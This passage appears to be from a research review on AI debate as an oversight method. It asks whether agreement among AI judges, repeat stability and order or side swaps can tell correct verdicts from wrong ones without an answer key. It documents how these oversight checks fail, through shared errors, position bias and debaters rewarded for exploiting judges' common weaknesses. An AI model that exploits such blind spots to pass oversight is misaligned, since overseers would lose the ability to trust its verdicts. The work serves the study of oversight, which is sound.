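### What researchers have run on debates

Researchers have run several parts of this study on debates. Khan and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compared how persuasive AI debaters are with how well the judge does. Carro and colleagues tested whether confidence identifies correct verdicts, but did not fit a threshold on one set of questions and check it on another.

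Elasky and colleagues looked for signs that debate will help a given judge. Debate beat consultancy in three of their five pairings of a debater and a judge. In those three, the judge worked through the problem for itself in at least 91% of its correct verdicts after full debates. In the other two, the rates were 31% and 53%. They needed an answer key because they counted only correct verdicts, but an experimenter could compute the rate over all verdicts without one. They present their explanation of when debate helps as a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings, and they did not test it on tasks without checkable answers.

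Most of the evidence on agreement, stability and swap invariance comes from AI judges of chatbot replies and similar material. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) is closer to debate because its judges grade replies from AI systems that argue with a user. A statistical model that inferred accuracy from the judges' agreement estimated it at 0.687 on one criterion, even after allowing for judges that tend to agree with each other. The average F1 score against the official labels was 0.244. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, so the size of the gap means little, but the strongest agreement was among models from the same family.

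In earlier experiments on questions of value, Carro and colleagues measured how consistent the judge was in debates and consultancies. The judge was perfectly consistent in some scenarios and averaged 77.7% consistency in consultancy. Without an answer key, nobody can tell whether higher consistency is better.

No published study appears to have computed agreement, stability and swap invariance on debate verdicts and then tested on held-out questions whether these metrics rank verdicts, judges and protocols correctly. Part of this work may not need new debates, because Carro and colleagues have published their 2026 data, which include verdicts from several AI judges on the same 100 questions with the debaters' arguments in both orders.

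## Agreement between judges

The best-known reason to trust a verdict on which many judges agree is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that an odd number k of judges choose between two answers, that each judge is right with probability p, and that their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is then

P = sum, for j from (k + 1)/2 to k, of C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j)

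where C(k, j) is the number of ways to pick j judges out of k. If p is above one half, P rises as the panel grows and approaches certainty. With p = 0.6, a majority of three judges is right 65% of the time, a majority of nine 73% and a majority of 101 about 98%. If p is below one half, a larger panel does worse. With p = 0.4, a majority of nine is right only 27% of the time.

The same assumptions give the value of a particular vote. If both answers are equally likely beforehand,

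odds that the majority is right = (p / (1 − p))^margin

where the margin is the number of votes for the majority answer minus the number against it. With p = 0.6, each extra vote of margin multiplies the odds by 1.5. A 2–1 verdict is right 60% of the time, a 3–0 verdict 77% and a 9–0 verdict 97%. This is the case for treating agreement as a sign of accuracy.

Judges are independent here if, given the right answer, one judge's error makes another's neither more nor less likely. Judges of AI debates can easily fail this condition. AI judges learned from much of the same text, so they may share a false belief. The judges of a debate all read the same transcript, so any gaps in it affect every judge. An argument that exploits a shared weakness will sway most of them, and training a debater to win rewards it for finding such arguments.

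If the transcript makes the wrong answer look better in 15% of debates, and most judges choose that answer, a panel of any size will be right at most 85% of the time.

### Questions that most judges get wrong

The psychologist Asher Koriat found a version of this problem in people who chose between two answers to general-knowledge questions. People who gave the more popular answer were more confident than those who gave the other one, even on questions that most people got wrong. For example, many people would pick Sydney over Canberra as the capital of Australia and feel sure of it. Koriat's explanation is that people draw on much the same clues, so when most of the clues favour one answer, most people choose it and feel confident, even if the clues are misleading.

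Agreement between judges may track accuracy in an experiment only because of which questions the experimenter chose. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time on ordinary questions and 20% of the time on misleading ones. Two judges who decide independently agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the ordinary questions, and on 68% of the misleading ones too. If 10% of the questions are misleading, their shared verdicts are right 85% of the time. If 40% are misleading, their shared verdicts are right 59% of the time. The agreement rate is still 68%, so an overseer cannot tell from it that the mix has changed.

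For an AI judge, the misleading questions are often those it would get wrong by itself. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2026) collected human labels of whether AI models' answers were correct. Many of the questions were about finance and accounting, such as how to value a bond. AI judges graded answers well mainly on questions they could answer themselves. A judge could agree with most of the human labels and still do badly on the questions it couldn't answer. *No Free Labels* recommends giving the judge a correct reference answer written by a person, but nobody has one for an uncheckable question.

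### The same wrong answer from different models

An experimenter might try to avoid shared errors by using models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how different such models are, using the answers hundreds of them gave to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They compared each pair of models only on questions both got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most questions by being right.

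In results for 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the figure was 42% for 349 models, compared with 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company shared more errors, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard, with the other measured features held equal. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This is a problem for panels, because an overseer would naturally choose the most accurate models as judges.

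Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had missed. An overseer weaker than the systems it judges would underrate them in the same way.

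Sometimes nearly every model makes the same mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions with up to ten options and found 160 that all of them missed. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 did. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. A few of these cases may be mistakes in the answer key. An overseer without the key would count all seven among the models' most reliable answers.

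Random choice is a weak standard of comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter one on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Each model answers each question five times, which gives 25 pairings of answers for any two models. The score is

(pairings in which both are wrong with the same answer) / (pairings in which at least one is wrong)

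The expected score depends on each model's error rate and on how often the other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question. Suppose two models are each wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 9% of pairings and at least one is wrong in 51%, a ratio of 18%. If the other models' wrong answers coincide 60% of the time, the expected score is 60% of that ratio, or 11%. A score above that means the pair is unusually alike. This comparison is good for choosing models for a panel, but it misses traps that catch all models equally, and a panel can't detect those.

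### How many independent opinions a panel holds

In a debate with two candidate answers, two judges who are both wrong always agree. The useful question is therefore how often they are wrong on the *same* questions. To measure this, the experimenter records a 1 for each wrong verdict and a 0 for each right one, and computes the correlation between the two judges' records. If the average correlation across all pairs is ρ, the number of effective votes in a panel of k judges is

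effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This formula, which discounts repeated verdicts on one question, also applies to similar judges. As the number of judges k grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/ρ, so if ρ is 0.4, no panel counts for more than 2.5 independent votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine models from seven companies. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

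The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. In a simulation where judges had the same error rates but made independent errors, the majority was right about 94% of the time. On two similar sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though finding the best judge requires the answer key. A statistical method that estimates each judge's accuracy from the votes alone scored 70.7% on the first set, slightly worse than a simple majority.

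Part of this shared error may come from the answer key. People often disagree about such sentences, so nine models that reject the majority's reading may also have a defensible one. But even on questions where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes.

Agreement helped to identify correct verdicts. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 questions and right on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% of the rest. Unanimity used as a metric has an AUROC of about 0.65, so it ranked the questions moderately well. But unanimous verdicts were far less reliable than they would be if the judges were independent, in which case Kohli puts their accuracy at 99.99% for nine judges of this quality.

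Adding judges doesn't help much. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on questions from the same three collections, and these panels were worth 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses AI judges to validate e-commerce labels, reports 2.6 effective votes from 21 judges. That panel still outperformed each of its members, so a panel can be useful even with few effective votes.

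Researchers disagree about how much of the overlap comes from model families (models from the same developer). In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. In Kohli's panel, it was about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them. The most similar pair in that panel, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel from 2.2 effective votes to 1.9. Mixing families probably removes near-duplicates, but it doesn't make the remaining judges independent.

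Near-duplicate judges can agree very often. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges to mark the first mistake in each record of an AI agent's attempt to fix software. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer for 52 of 57 attempts. The next most similar pair of main judges, GPT-5.5 and o3, agreed on 21.

Shen and colleagues also checked the judges' answers. They restarted the agent from many points in each failed attempt and measured how often it still succeeded, to find the step where its chances fell most. Each of the two GPT-6 judges named that step in only 3 of 47 failed attempts. The test is a little unfair to the judges, because the first mistake isn't always the one that ruins the attempt. Still, the judges' agreement would not have helped an overseer who used their labels to decide where to restart the agent.

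The same clustering appears among judges of debate replies. In *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, the average correlation was 0.84 between Claude Opus 4's and Claude Sonnet 4's scores and 0.77 between GPT-4.1's and GPT-4o's. In one exchange, a user argued that the Earth is not flat. The AI system was supposed to argue back but gave more evidence that the Earth is round. All six leading AI judges passed the reply on all four criteria, while the official annotators failed it on all four.

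Judges based on a much smaller model, LLaMA-8B, had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.27 with the leading judges. But they hardly agreed with one another either, so part of the difference may be noise, which adds no information even though it is independent of the other judges' votes.

The best additions to a panel are judges who are reasonably accurate and make different mistakes from the existing members. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the ones they added ranked between 15th and 32nd. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and their members' errors were considerably more varied.

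However, this search used human labels, as does any estimate of effective votes, because the correlation between judges' errors can't be computed without knowing which verdicts are wrong. For uncheckable questions, an overseer can only reuse the discount estimated on checkable ones. Kohli's results are somewhat encouraging, because the number of effective votes stayed between 1.9 and 2.5 across question sets, prompts and temperatures. But in all of these tasks the judge picked one of two or three labels, and none involved a debate.

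### Reading an agreement rate

Raw agreement also counts the matches that judges would produce by chance. Suppose that two judges ignore the arguments and each pick the first speaker in a random 90% of debates. They will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of debates. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two judges, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two judges would reach if each kept their own voting habits but voted independently of the question. These two judges have a kappa of zero. If they had chosen each speaker half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 82% would give a kappa of 0.64.

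Kappa can be low even for accurate judges when the same verdict is nearly always right. Suppose two judges mark single answers as correct or incorrect, err independently and are each right 95% of the time. Their kappa is 0.81 if half of the answers are correct, but 0.45 if 95% of them are. In a debate, the experimenter can avoid this problem by putting the true answer first in half of the transcripts.

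Chance correction doesn't account for shared errors. Two copies of one model that always give the same verdicts have a kappa of 1 whether they are right 90% of the time or 50%. For panels, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that allows any number of judges. In Kohli's three sets of questions, alpha was 0.55, 0.55 and 0.58, while the panel's accuracy was 72%, 78% and 89%. Three sets are too few to fit a relationship, but an overseer who had only alpha would have seen almost no difference between the sets.

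An agreement rate can also make judges look further apart than they are. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 AI judges to compare pairs of chatbot replies, first overall and then on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. The main analysis left out two judges whose choices depended heavily on the order of the replies. When two of the remaining judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. For example, the 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two replies about home workouts. All 19 found one reply more specific and all 18 who gave a consistent answer found the other more insightful, but the judges disagreed about which quality mattered more.

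Differing priorities don't explain every disagreement between the judges. When they chose different winners, they agreed only 66% of the time on which reply had the more correct final answer, and 64% of the time on which was more factually accurate. An overseer who collects separate verdicts on facts and on priorities can at least see whether the judges disagree about one or both.

### Panels that judge debates

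Carro and colleagues tested panels on debates with known answers. Their experiments with people had 507 participants. In one experiment, people in groups of two to four each gave a verdict on a debate, then discussed it for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Carro and colleagues also combined individual verdicts into group votes afterwards, sometimes giving more weight to people who reported more confidence.

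The weighted vote was right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. An unweighted vote rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Since the figures before the debate are also group votes, these gains mostly measure the effect of the debate. Weighted voting added about 4 points to the 61.3% that individuals scored after the same debates. Three independent judges with 61.3% accuracy each would have a majority accuracy of about 67%, so the human votes may have been close to independent. But the percentages are consistent with a total of 72 groups, which would give the 65.3% a margin of error of about 11 points.

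Discussion did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase could easily be due to chance.

In the AI panels, some judges again started with a planted false belief and the others with a true one. Panels of three were split two to one, and panels of seven were split four to three. No voting method significantly improved the group's accuracy. After a debate, the accuracy of a majority vote among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.5% to 53.8%, and that of a weighted vote from 52.5% to 55.3%. Panels of seven did not reliably do better.

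This result is less surprising given that half of the panels had a majority with the false belief. These judges seldom changed their minds, so those panels usually voted for the planted error. The experiment shows what happens to a panel when most of its members share a mistake, but it doesn't measure how often AI judges share mistakes that nobody gave them.

When panels of three copies of the same model discussed a question, a judge who alone held the correct belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone held the false belief adopted it 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures for judges in the minority were 16.5% and 8.6%. The correct minorities gave way more often even though they had reported slightly more confidence (81.5 against 78.7 out of 100). This is only weak evidence against the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, because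 Carro and colleagues found that the difference could be due to chance after they accounted for confidence. They also suggest that the judges with the false belief may have followed their instructions more firmly.

In panels of different models, the pattern was reversed. Correct minorities switched to the majority's wrong answer 18.7% of the time in panels of three and 11.1% in panels of seven, while wrong minorities switched to the correct answer 25.8% and 27.8% of the time. The difference from the uniform panels was statistically clear only with seven judges. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personal backgrounds, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models. Carro and colleagues call all their results on panels preliminary.

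### Agreement before and after the judges talk

Discussion makes judges agree more, mainly because judges in the minority switch to the majority's answer. In the uniform panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time and judges in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, those rates were 53.8% and 5.1%. These changes brought the panels closer to unanimity whether or not the majority was right.

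If three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time split 2–1, their majority answer has a 60% chance of being right. That chance doesn't change if the third judge then gives way to the other two without hearing anything new about the question. But an overseer who sees only the final 3–0 vote and treats the judges as independent would put it at 77%. Forcing a consensus can even make the verdict less accurate, as it did for Carro and colleagues' uniform panels. Accuracy fell most, from 92.6% to 81.9%, in those where most judges had started with the true belief.

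Koriat's *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse* (2015) similarly argues that discussion among people amplifies the tendency they start with, so it helps when most of them are right and hurts when most are wrong.

Discussion can still add information if one judge knows or has noticed something the others have not. This may be why the mixed panels of seven improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they deliberated, while the uniform panels of seven fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. When discussion adds information, the final agreement is better evidence than the first vote. How much better depends on the panel and the discussion rules, so the experimenter would have to estimate the difference on checkable questions with the same panel and rules.

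It is safer to record each judge's verdict before any discussion and compute agreement from those verdicts. Even then, the judges are only weakly independent, because they have read the same transcript and, if they are AI models, probably share much of their training. When Kohli's nine models agreed unanimously without any discussion, they were still wrong on one question in eleven.

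## Repeats, rewording and swapped sides with a single judge

An overseer with only one judge can still compare that judge's verdicts with each other. Repeating an identical question tests stability, and changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the instructions or the order of the speakers, tests invariance. When a question has one right answer, a changed verdict means the judge was wrong at least once. An unchanged verdict can also be wrong, and measuring how often requires an answer key.

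### Repeating a question and changing it

A judge can give the same verdict on every repeat and still fail an invariance test. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) gave four small AI judges pairs of replies to the same request and set each judge to always produce its most likely output. On a sample of 100 pairs, no judge changed a verdict when it read the same replies in the same order again. When the two replies swapped places, each judge changed between 19 and 47 of its 100 verdicts.

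Because most judges also change some verdicts at random, an experimenter should repeat the question within each order to separate randomness from the effect of order. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge picks a particular answer when that answer comes first, and p₂ the probability when it comes second. Two verdicts from different orders conflict with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Two verdicts from the same order conflict, on average over the two orders, with probability p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂). Subtracting the second from the first gives

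conflicts after a swap − conflicts on a repeat = (p₁ − p₂)²

so the difference is the squared effect of order. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), which tests AI judges that compare edited images, gives both rates. One judge, Qwen3.5, reversed 10.5% of its verdicts when it saw an identical question again and 60.9% after a swap. The difference is 0.504, so if we ignore ties, the order typically changed the judge's probability of picking an image by about 0.7.

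Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, collected 50 verdicts from each of two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 pairs of replies. The flip rate of a question is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one:

flip rate = 1 − (count of the most common verdict) / (number of verdicts)

The flip rate averaged 13.6%, but the flips were concentrated in a minority of questions. Half of the questions had a flip rate of about 5% or less, 28% had one above 20%, and one reached 56%, which is possible because the judges could also declare a tie. The order of the replies was random on each attempt, so these rates combine the judges' own randomness with the effect of order. Yagubyan also tried a second prompt with the same meaning on ten of the questions, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of cases.

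Yagubyan estimates that the majority of 11 verdicts has a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. But the study had no answer key, so the majority of 50 shows only which verdict the judge gives most often. The study also deliberately used replies of similar quality, which the judges scored 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average. Many of the flips may therefore have come from pairs in which neither reply was better.

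*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports lower flip rates with ten verdicts per question and a fixed order. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict all ten times on 92.5% of 80 questions in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 82% in one order and 76% in the other. On the remaining questions, the average flip rate was between 32% and 39% for both judges. Repeating the question therefore identifies a small group of contested questions but can't rank the rest, including any that the judge always gets wrong.

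### Order swaps and side swaps in a debate

In a debate, an experimenter can exchange the debaters in two ways, and the results mean different things.

| Test | What changes | Possible causes of a changed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Nothing | Randomness in the judge |
| Order swap | The order in which the judge reads a finished debate | Randomness in the judge, or the order |
| Side swap | The answer that each debater defends, in a new debate | Randomness in the judge, the skill of the debaters, or new arguments |

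Swapping the order of the debaters' speeches isolates the effect of reading order only if they write the speeches at the same time. If the second debater replies to the first, the swap puts the reply before the argument it answers. The experimenter then has to run a new debate with the other debater speaking first, which changes the arguments as well as the order.

A side swap tests whether the judge follows the answer or the debater. Suppose Alice argues for Alaska in the vacation debate, then she and Bob swap sides so that she argues for Bali, and the judge picks Alice both times. The judge has chosen both places, probably because Alice is the better debater. An order swap would not reveal this, because Alice's case for Alaska would be just as persuasive whether it came first or second.

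A new debate also produces new arguments, so the judge might have changed its verdict even if Alice had argued for Alaska again. The experimenter should also rerun the debate without exchanging sides and compare the two flip rates. If both debaters are copies of the same model, they are equally skilled, so exchanging sides adds nothing to a rerun.

In both kinds of swap, the experimenter can report the result as an error rate:

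swap error = 1 − swap invariance

Ai, Liu and colleagues (*LLMAdBench*, 2026) extend the swap error to ties by also counting an error when a tie becomes a win or a win becomes a tie. They tested eight judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on pairs of chatbot replies that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. The swap error averaged 31.4% and was 24.4% for the best judge. A judge that picked one of the three verdicts at random would have a swap error of 67%. The judges' verdicts matched the human verdicts on only 44% to 50% of the comparisons.

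Swap error also depends on how close the two answers are. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, reversed 1,850 pairs of replies, most of which had a clearer winner than two placements of the same advertisement. JEV, a commercial judge that returns only a verdict and its probability, changed 95 verdicts, or about 5%. GPT-6 Astra was the most stable judge tested. Because most of these pairs were easier to judge, comparing the figures with those from *LLMAdBench* does not show that the newer judges are six times as reliable. Only 3 of JEV's 95 changed verdicts had a probability of 0.9 or more, so for this judge the swap mostly identified verdicts that already had a low probability.

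### Position bias in debates

Position bias is a tendency to favour a speaker because of when they speak. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, people judged debates about detective stories with known culprits. They were right 63% of the time when the debater arguing for the true culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. The judges therefore picked the first speaker about 61% of the time overall, and only 4 percentage points more often when that speaker was right (63%) than when that speaker was wrong (59%).

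Differences between the stories, as well as speaking order, may have caused the gap. The study used four stories, and the true side spoke first in every debate about two of them and second in every debate about the other two. If the first two stories were easier, the same gap would appear. Running each story in both orders would have separated the two explanations.

Different judges favour different positions. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 favoured the side that spoke last, and in Carro and colleagues' 2025 debates the second speaker also had an advantage. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tested judges on replies instead of debates and found that most AI judges favoured the first reply. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o-mini preferred the first reply on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17,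 which could be chance. An overseer therefore has to measure the bias of each judge instead of applying a standard correction.

Labels alone can affect a judge's choice. GPT-3.5 preferred sides labeled "B" to sides labeled "A". Khan and colleagues found that some AI debate judges kept choosing answer A after the arguments were swapped, so swapping could sharply change the judges' accuracy. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025), which uses debates to identify fake news, tests speaking order and side labels separately on 200 articles. It counts a judge as strongly consistent if its score moves by no more than 5 points on a 35-point scale, but a shift of that size could still change the winner of a close debate.

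The simplest correction is to put the true answer first in half of the debates. This stops position bias from raising or lowering the judge's measured accuracy, but each verdict still depends partly on position. In the detective debates, balanced accuracy is about 52%, the average of 63% and 41%.

Another correction is to have the judge read every debate in both orders. If the judge reports probabilities, the overseer can average them. Li, Miao and colleagues do this with JEV and treat it as a way to make verdicts more robust, not more accurate. If the judge reports only verdicts, the overseer can use the two-order rule, which keeps a verdict only when both orders give the same one. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* points out that this rule filters out unstable verdicts without resolving them. Qwen3.5 would lose more than half of its verdicts under it.

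### How often a verdict that survives a swap is right

Shaik and colleagues measured accuracy separately for verdicts that stayed the same when the two replies swapped places and verdicts that changed. They used 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a test set for AI judges in which one reply in each pair is objectively better. Across the four judges, verdicts that stayed the same were right 60% to 69% of the time. Those that changed were right 47% to 51% of the time in the original order.

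Since changed verdicts are right exactly half the time over the two orders, the value of the test depends on the accuracy of the verdicts that survive. If f is the swap error and a is the accuracy of the surviving verdicts, then

mean accuracy = (1 − f) × a + f × ½

and the two-order rule improves on the mean accuracy by

gain = f × (a − ½)

The four judges had swap errors between 31% and 50%. A judge with a swap error of 40% and an accuracy of 65% on surviving verdicts has a mean accuracy of 59%. The two-order rule raises this to 65% but leaves 40% of the questions without a verdict. About half of the judge's errors survive the swap, since 35% of the surviving verdicts are wrong. If a debate misleads a judge so badly that its surviving verdicts are right less than half the time, the rule lowers accuracy.

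Some researchers use a stricter score, consistent accuracy, which *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) defines as the share of questions on which the judge is right in both orders. When the judge chooses between two answers, this equals the mean accuracy minus f/2, so the judge in this example would score 39%. The score combines accuracy and invariance, but it requires an answer key.

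Running the judge twice also doubles the compute. Shaik and colleagues tried to use a judge's internal activations, recorded just before the first verdict, to predict whether the verdict would change after a swap. Their predictors had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.85, and between 0.69 and 0.85 on a second set of replies without refitting. But they predict only whether a verdict will change, not whether it is wrong, and they need access to the model's internals.

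All of these pairs were replies, and no published study appears to have split the accuracy of debate verdicts in this way.

### Answers that are stable and wrong

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested how well stability predicts correct answers to exam questions. Fifty-three participants from a graduate computer science course ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Participants asked a model each of their assigned questions 50 times, which produced 265,000 answers in total. Ding checked whether the most common answer to a question was correct more often when a larger share of the 50 answers matched it.

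Ding ran this comparison for 12 combinations of model, prompt and question set. The rank correlation was positive in all of them, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. It was generally higher on AIME, where there are far more possible wrong answers and a model is less likely to repeat one by chance.

On GPQA, the correlation was lowest for GPT-4.1, the most consistent model. On average, 89% of its answers to a question matched its most common one, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions. But GPT-4.1's most common answer was right 48% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-4.1 mini. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers matched, and the most common answer in those cases was wrong 48% of the time.

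An overseer who accepted only those answers would gain very little. The accepted answers would be right 52% of the time and the rejected ones about 35%, and the overseer would accept about 70% of the model's errors. The filter worked better for GPT-4.1 mini when participants told it to reason step by step. The filter would then accept 59% of the answers, including about 40% of the errors. Of the accepted answers, 72% would be right, compared with 58% of all answers.

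The participants wrote their own prompts, and on 28% of the questions GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every participant who ran them, so random variation in prompts doesn't explain the errors. Some of the consistency came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer kept the same content across the different orders for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, rather than the expected 25%. So a model can give the same letter on nearly every repeat but change its answer when the options are reordered.

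The GPT-4.1 models date from April 2025 and don't reason at length before they answer. Ding therefore ran a smaller check on three newer models from Anthropic, with 48 GPQA questions and ten answers per question. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, with at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions. Of its answers on those questions, 36% were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right more often overall (63% against 58%), and 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. The rank correlation was 0.74 for Sonnet, 0.44 for Opus and 0.29 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The margins of error are wide with 48 questions, but the most consistent model was again not the most accurate.

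The newer models also shared errors with GPT-4.1. On 14 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet got wrong, they chose the same wrong option ten times, compared with about five expected from their general preferences for certain letters. All four models got the same six questions wrong. The answer key may be wrong on some of these, because on one of them every model chose D and the key lists B.

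Stability was more useful for deciding when to stop asking. Ding found that stopping once a consensus had formed reduced the number of answers needed by 60% on average, with the same error rate. An early consensus predicts the model's answer after 50 attempts.

### Wrong answers that survive ten kinds of change

If repeating a question doesn't expose an error, changing the question might. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested this on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 800 finance questions. Three sets of multiple-choice questions came from professional exams, and a fourth set asked for calculations from financial tables. Another model wrote three variants of each question for up to ten kinds of change:

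- shuffling the options, relabelling them, or rewording the wrong ones
- paraphrasing the question or translating it
- adding true background information or irrelevant text
- swapping conditions that are symmetric
- negating the question, which changes the right answer in a predictable way
- asking again with different reasoning instructions

For each question and kind of change, Zhang and colleagues scored how consistent the answers to the original and its variants were. If H is the entropy of the answers, which is zero when they are all the same, and n is the number of answers, the score for multiple-choice questions is 1 − H / log n. They call answers consistent if the score is at least 0.8. Altogether they had 23,170 observations:

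| | Right | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent (accepted) | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent (rejected) | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 | 8.7% |

An overseer who accepts only consistent answers reduces the error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%. But the accepted answers, which make up 90% of all answers, still contain 1,213 of the 2,014 errors, or 60%. They would contain 90% of the errors if consistency were unrelated to correctness. Consistency separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.66, close to the 0.65 for unanimity in Kohli's panel.

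The test gives less protection when the model is wrong more often. The overseer accepts 92.5% of the right answers and 60.2% of the wrong ones. If those rates stayed the same on questions the model gets wrong half the time, 39% of the accepted answers would be wrong. The rates may also change, as GPT-4.1's results on GPQA suggest.

Of the 1,213 consistent errors, 77.7% had the same wrong answer on every variant. That figure is probably too low. With four answers, one different answer lowers the score to 0.59, so only unanimous answers can reach 0.8 on multiple-choice questions. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the rest of the consistent errors weren't identical.

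The same arithmetic weakens their argument that the choice of threshold hardly matters. They found that consistent errors made up 7.2% of all observations at a threshold of 0.5 and 5.05% at a threshold of 1.0, with almost no change above 0.6. But a set of four answers can't score between 0.6 and 1, so raising the threshold within that range can't reject any more sets. A stricter test would need more variants of each question.

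Consistent errors appeared under every kind of change, making up between 3.5% and 9.7% of observations for both models, except for Claude Opus 4.5 on negated questions (0.2%). The share of errors that passed the test varied more between question sets, from 48% for the easiest exam to 58% and 60% for the other two exams and 83% for the calculations. The high share for the calculations goes against the idea that errors scatter when there are many possible answers. A model that picks the wrong row of a table will calculate the same wrong number each time, however the question is worded.

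The two models were both consistently wrong on 159 of the 4,264 observations they had in common, 3.5 times the 45 that Zhang and colleagues would expect if the models' errors were independent. The 45 seems to cover shared errors of every kind, of which there were 282, so the ratio may be closer to six. Some of the excess would occur even without shared beliefs, because some questions are harder for any model. The 23,170 observations come from only 800 questions, so they provide much less evidence than 23,170 independent observations would.

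*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) builds a risk score for panels of AI judges. The score combines how much the verdicts change when the order or the scoring instructions change with the panel's uncertainty and how far each judge departs from the others. It needs no answer key. On five sets of questions with known answers, its AUROC for finding wrong majority verdicts was between 0.63 and 0.79. On MMLU, a set of general-knowledge exam questions, the panel was wrong on 23% of all questions and on 6% of the half with the lowest risk scores.

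Altering the questions may add little. Judging by the number of verdicts they report, Ba and colleagues appear to have altered the questions in only three of the five sets, and MMLU wasn't one of them. In those three, the combined score's AUROC was 0.01 to 0.03 higher than the best alternative's, and two of the three had fewer than 100 test questions.

### Choosing between judges by consistency

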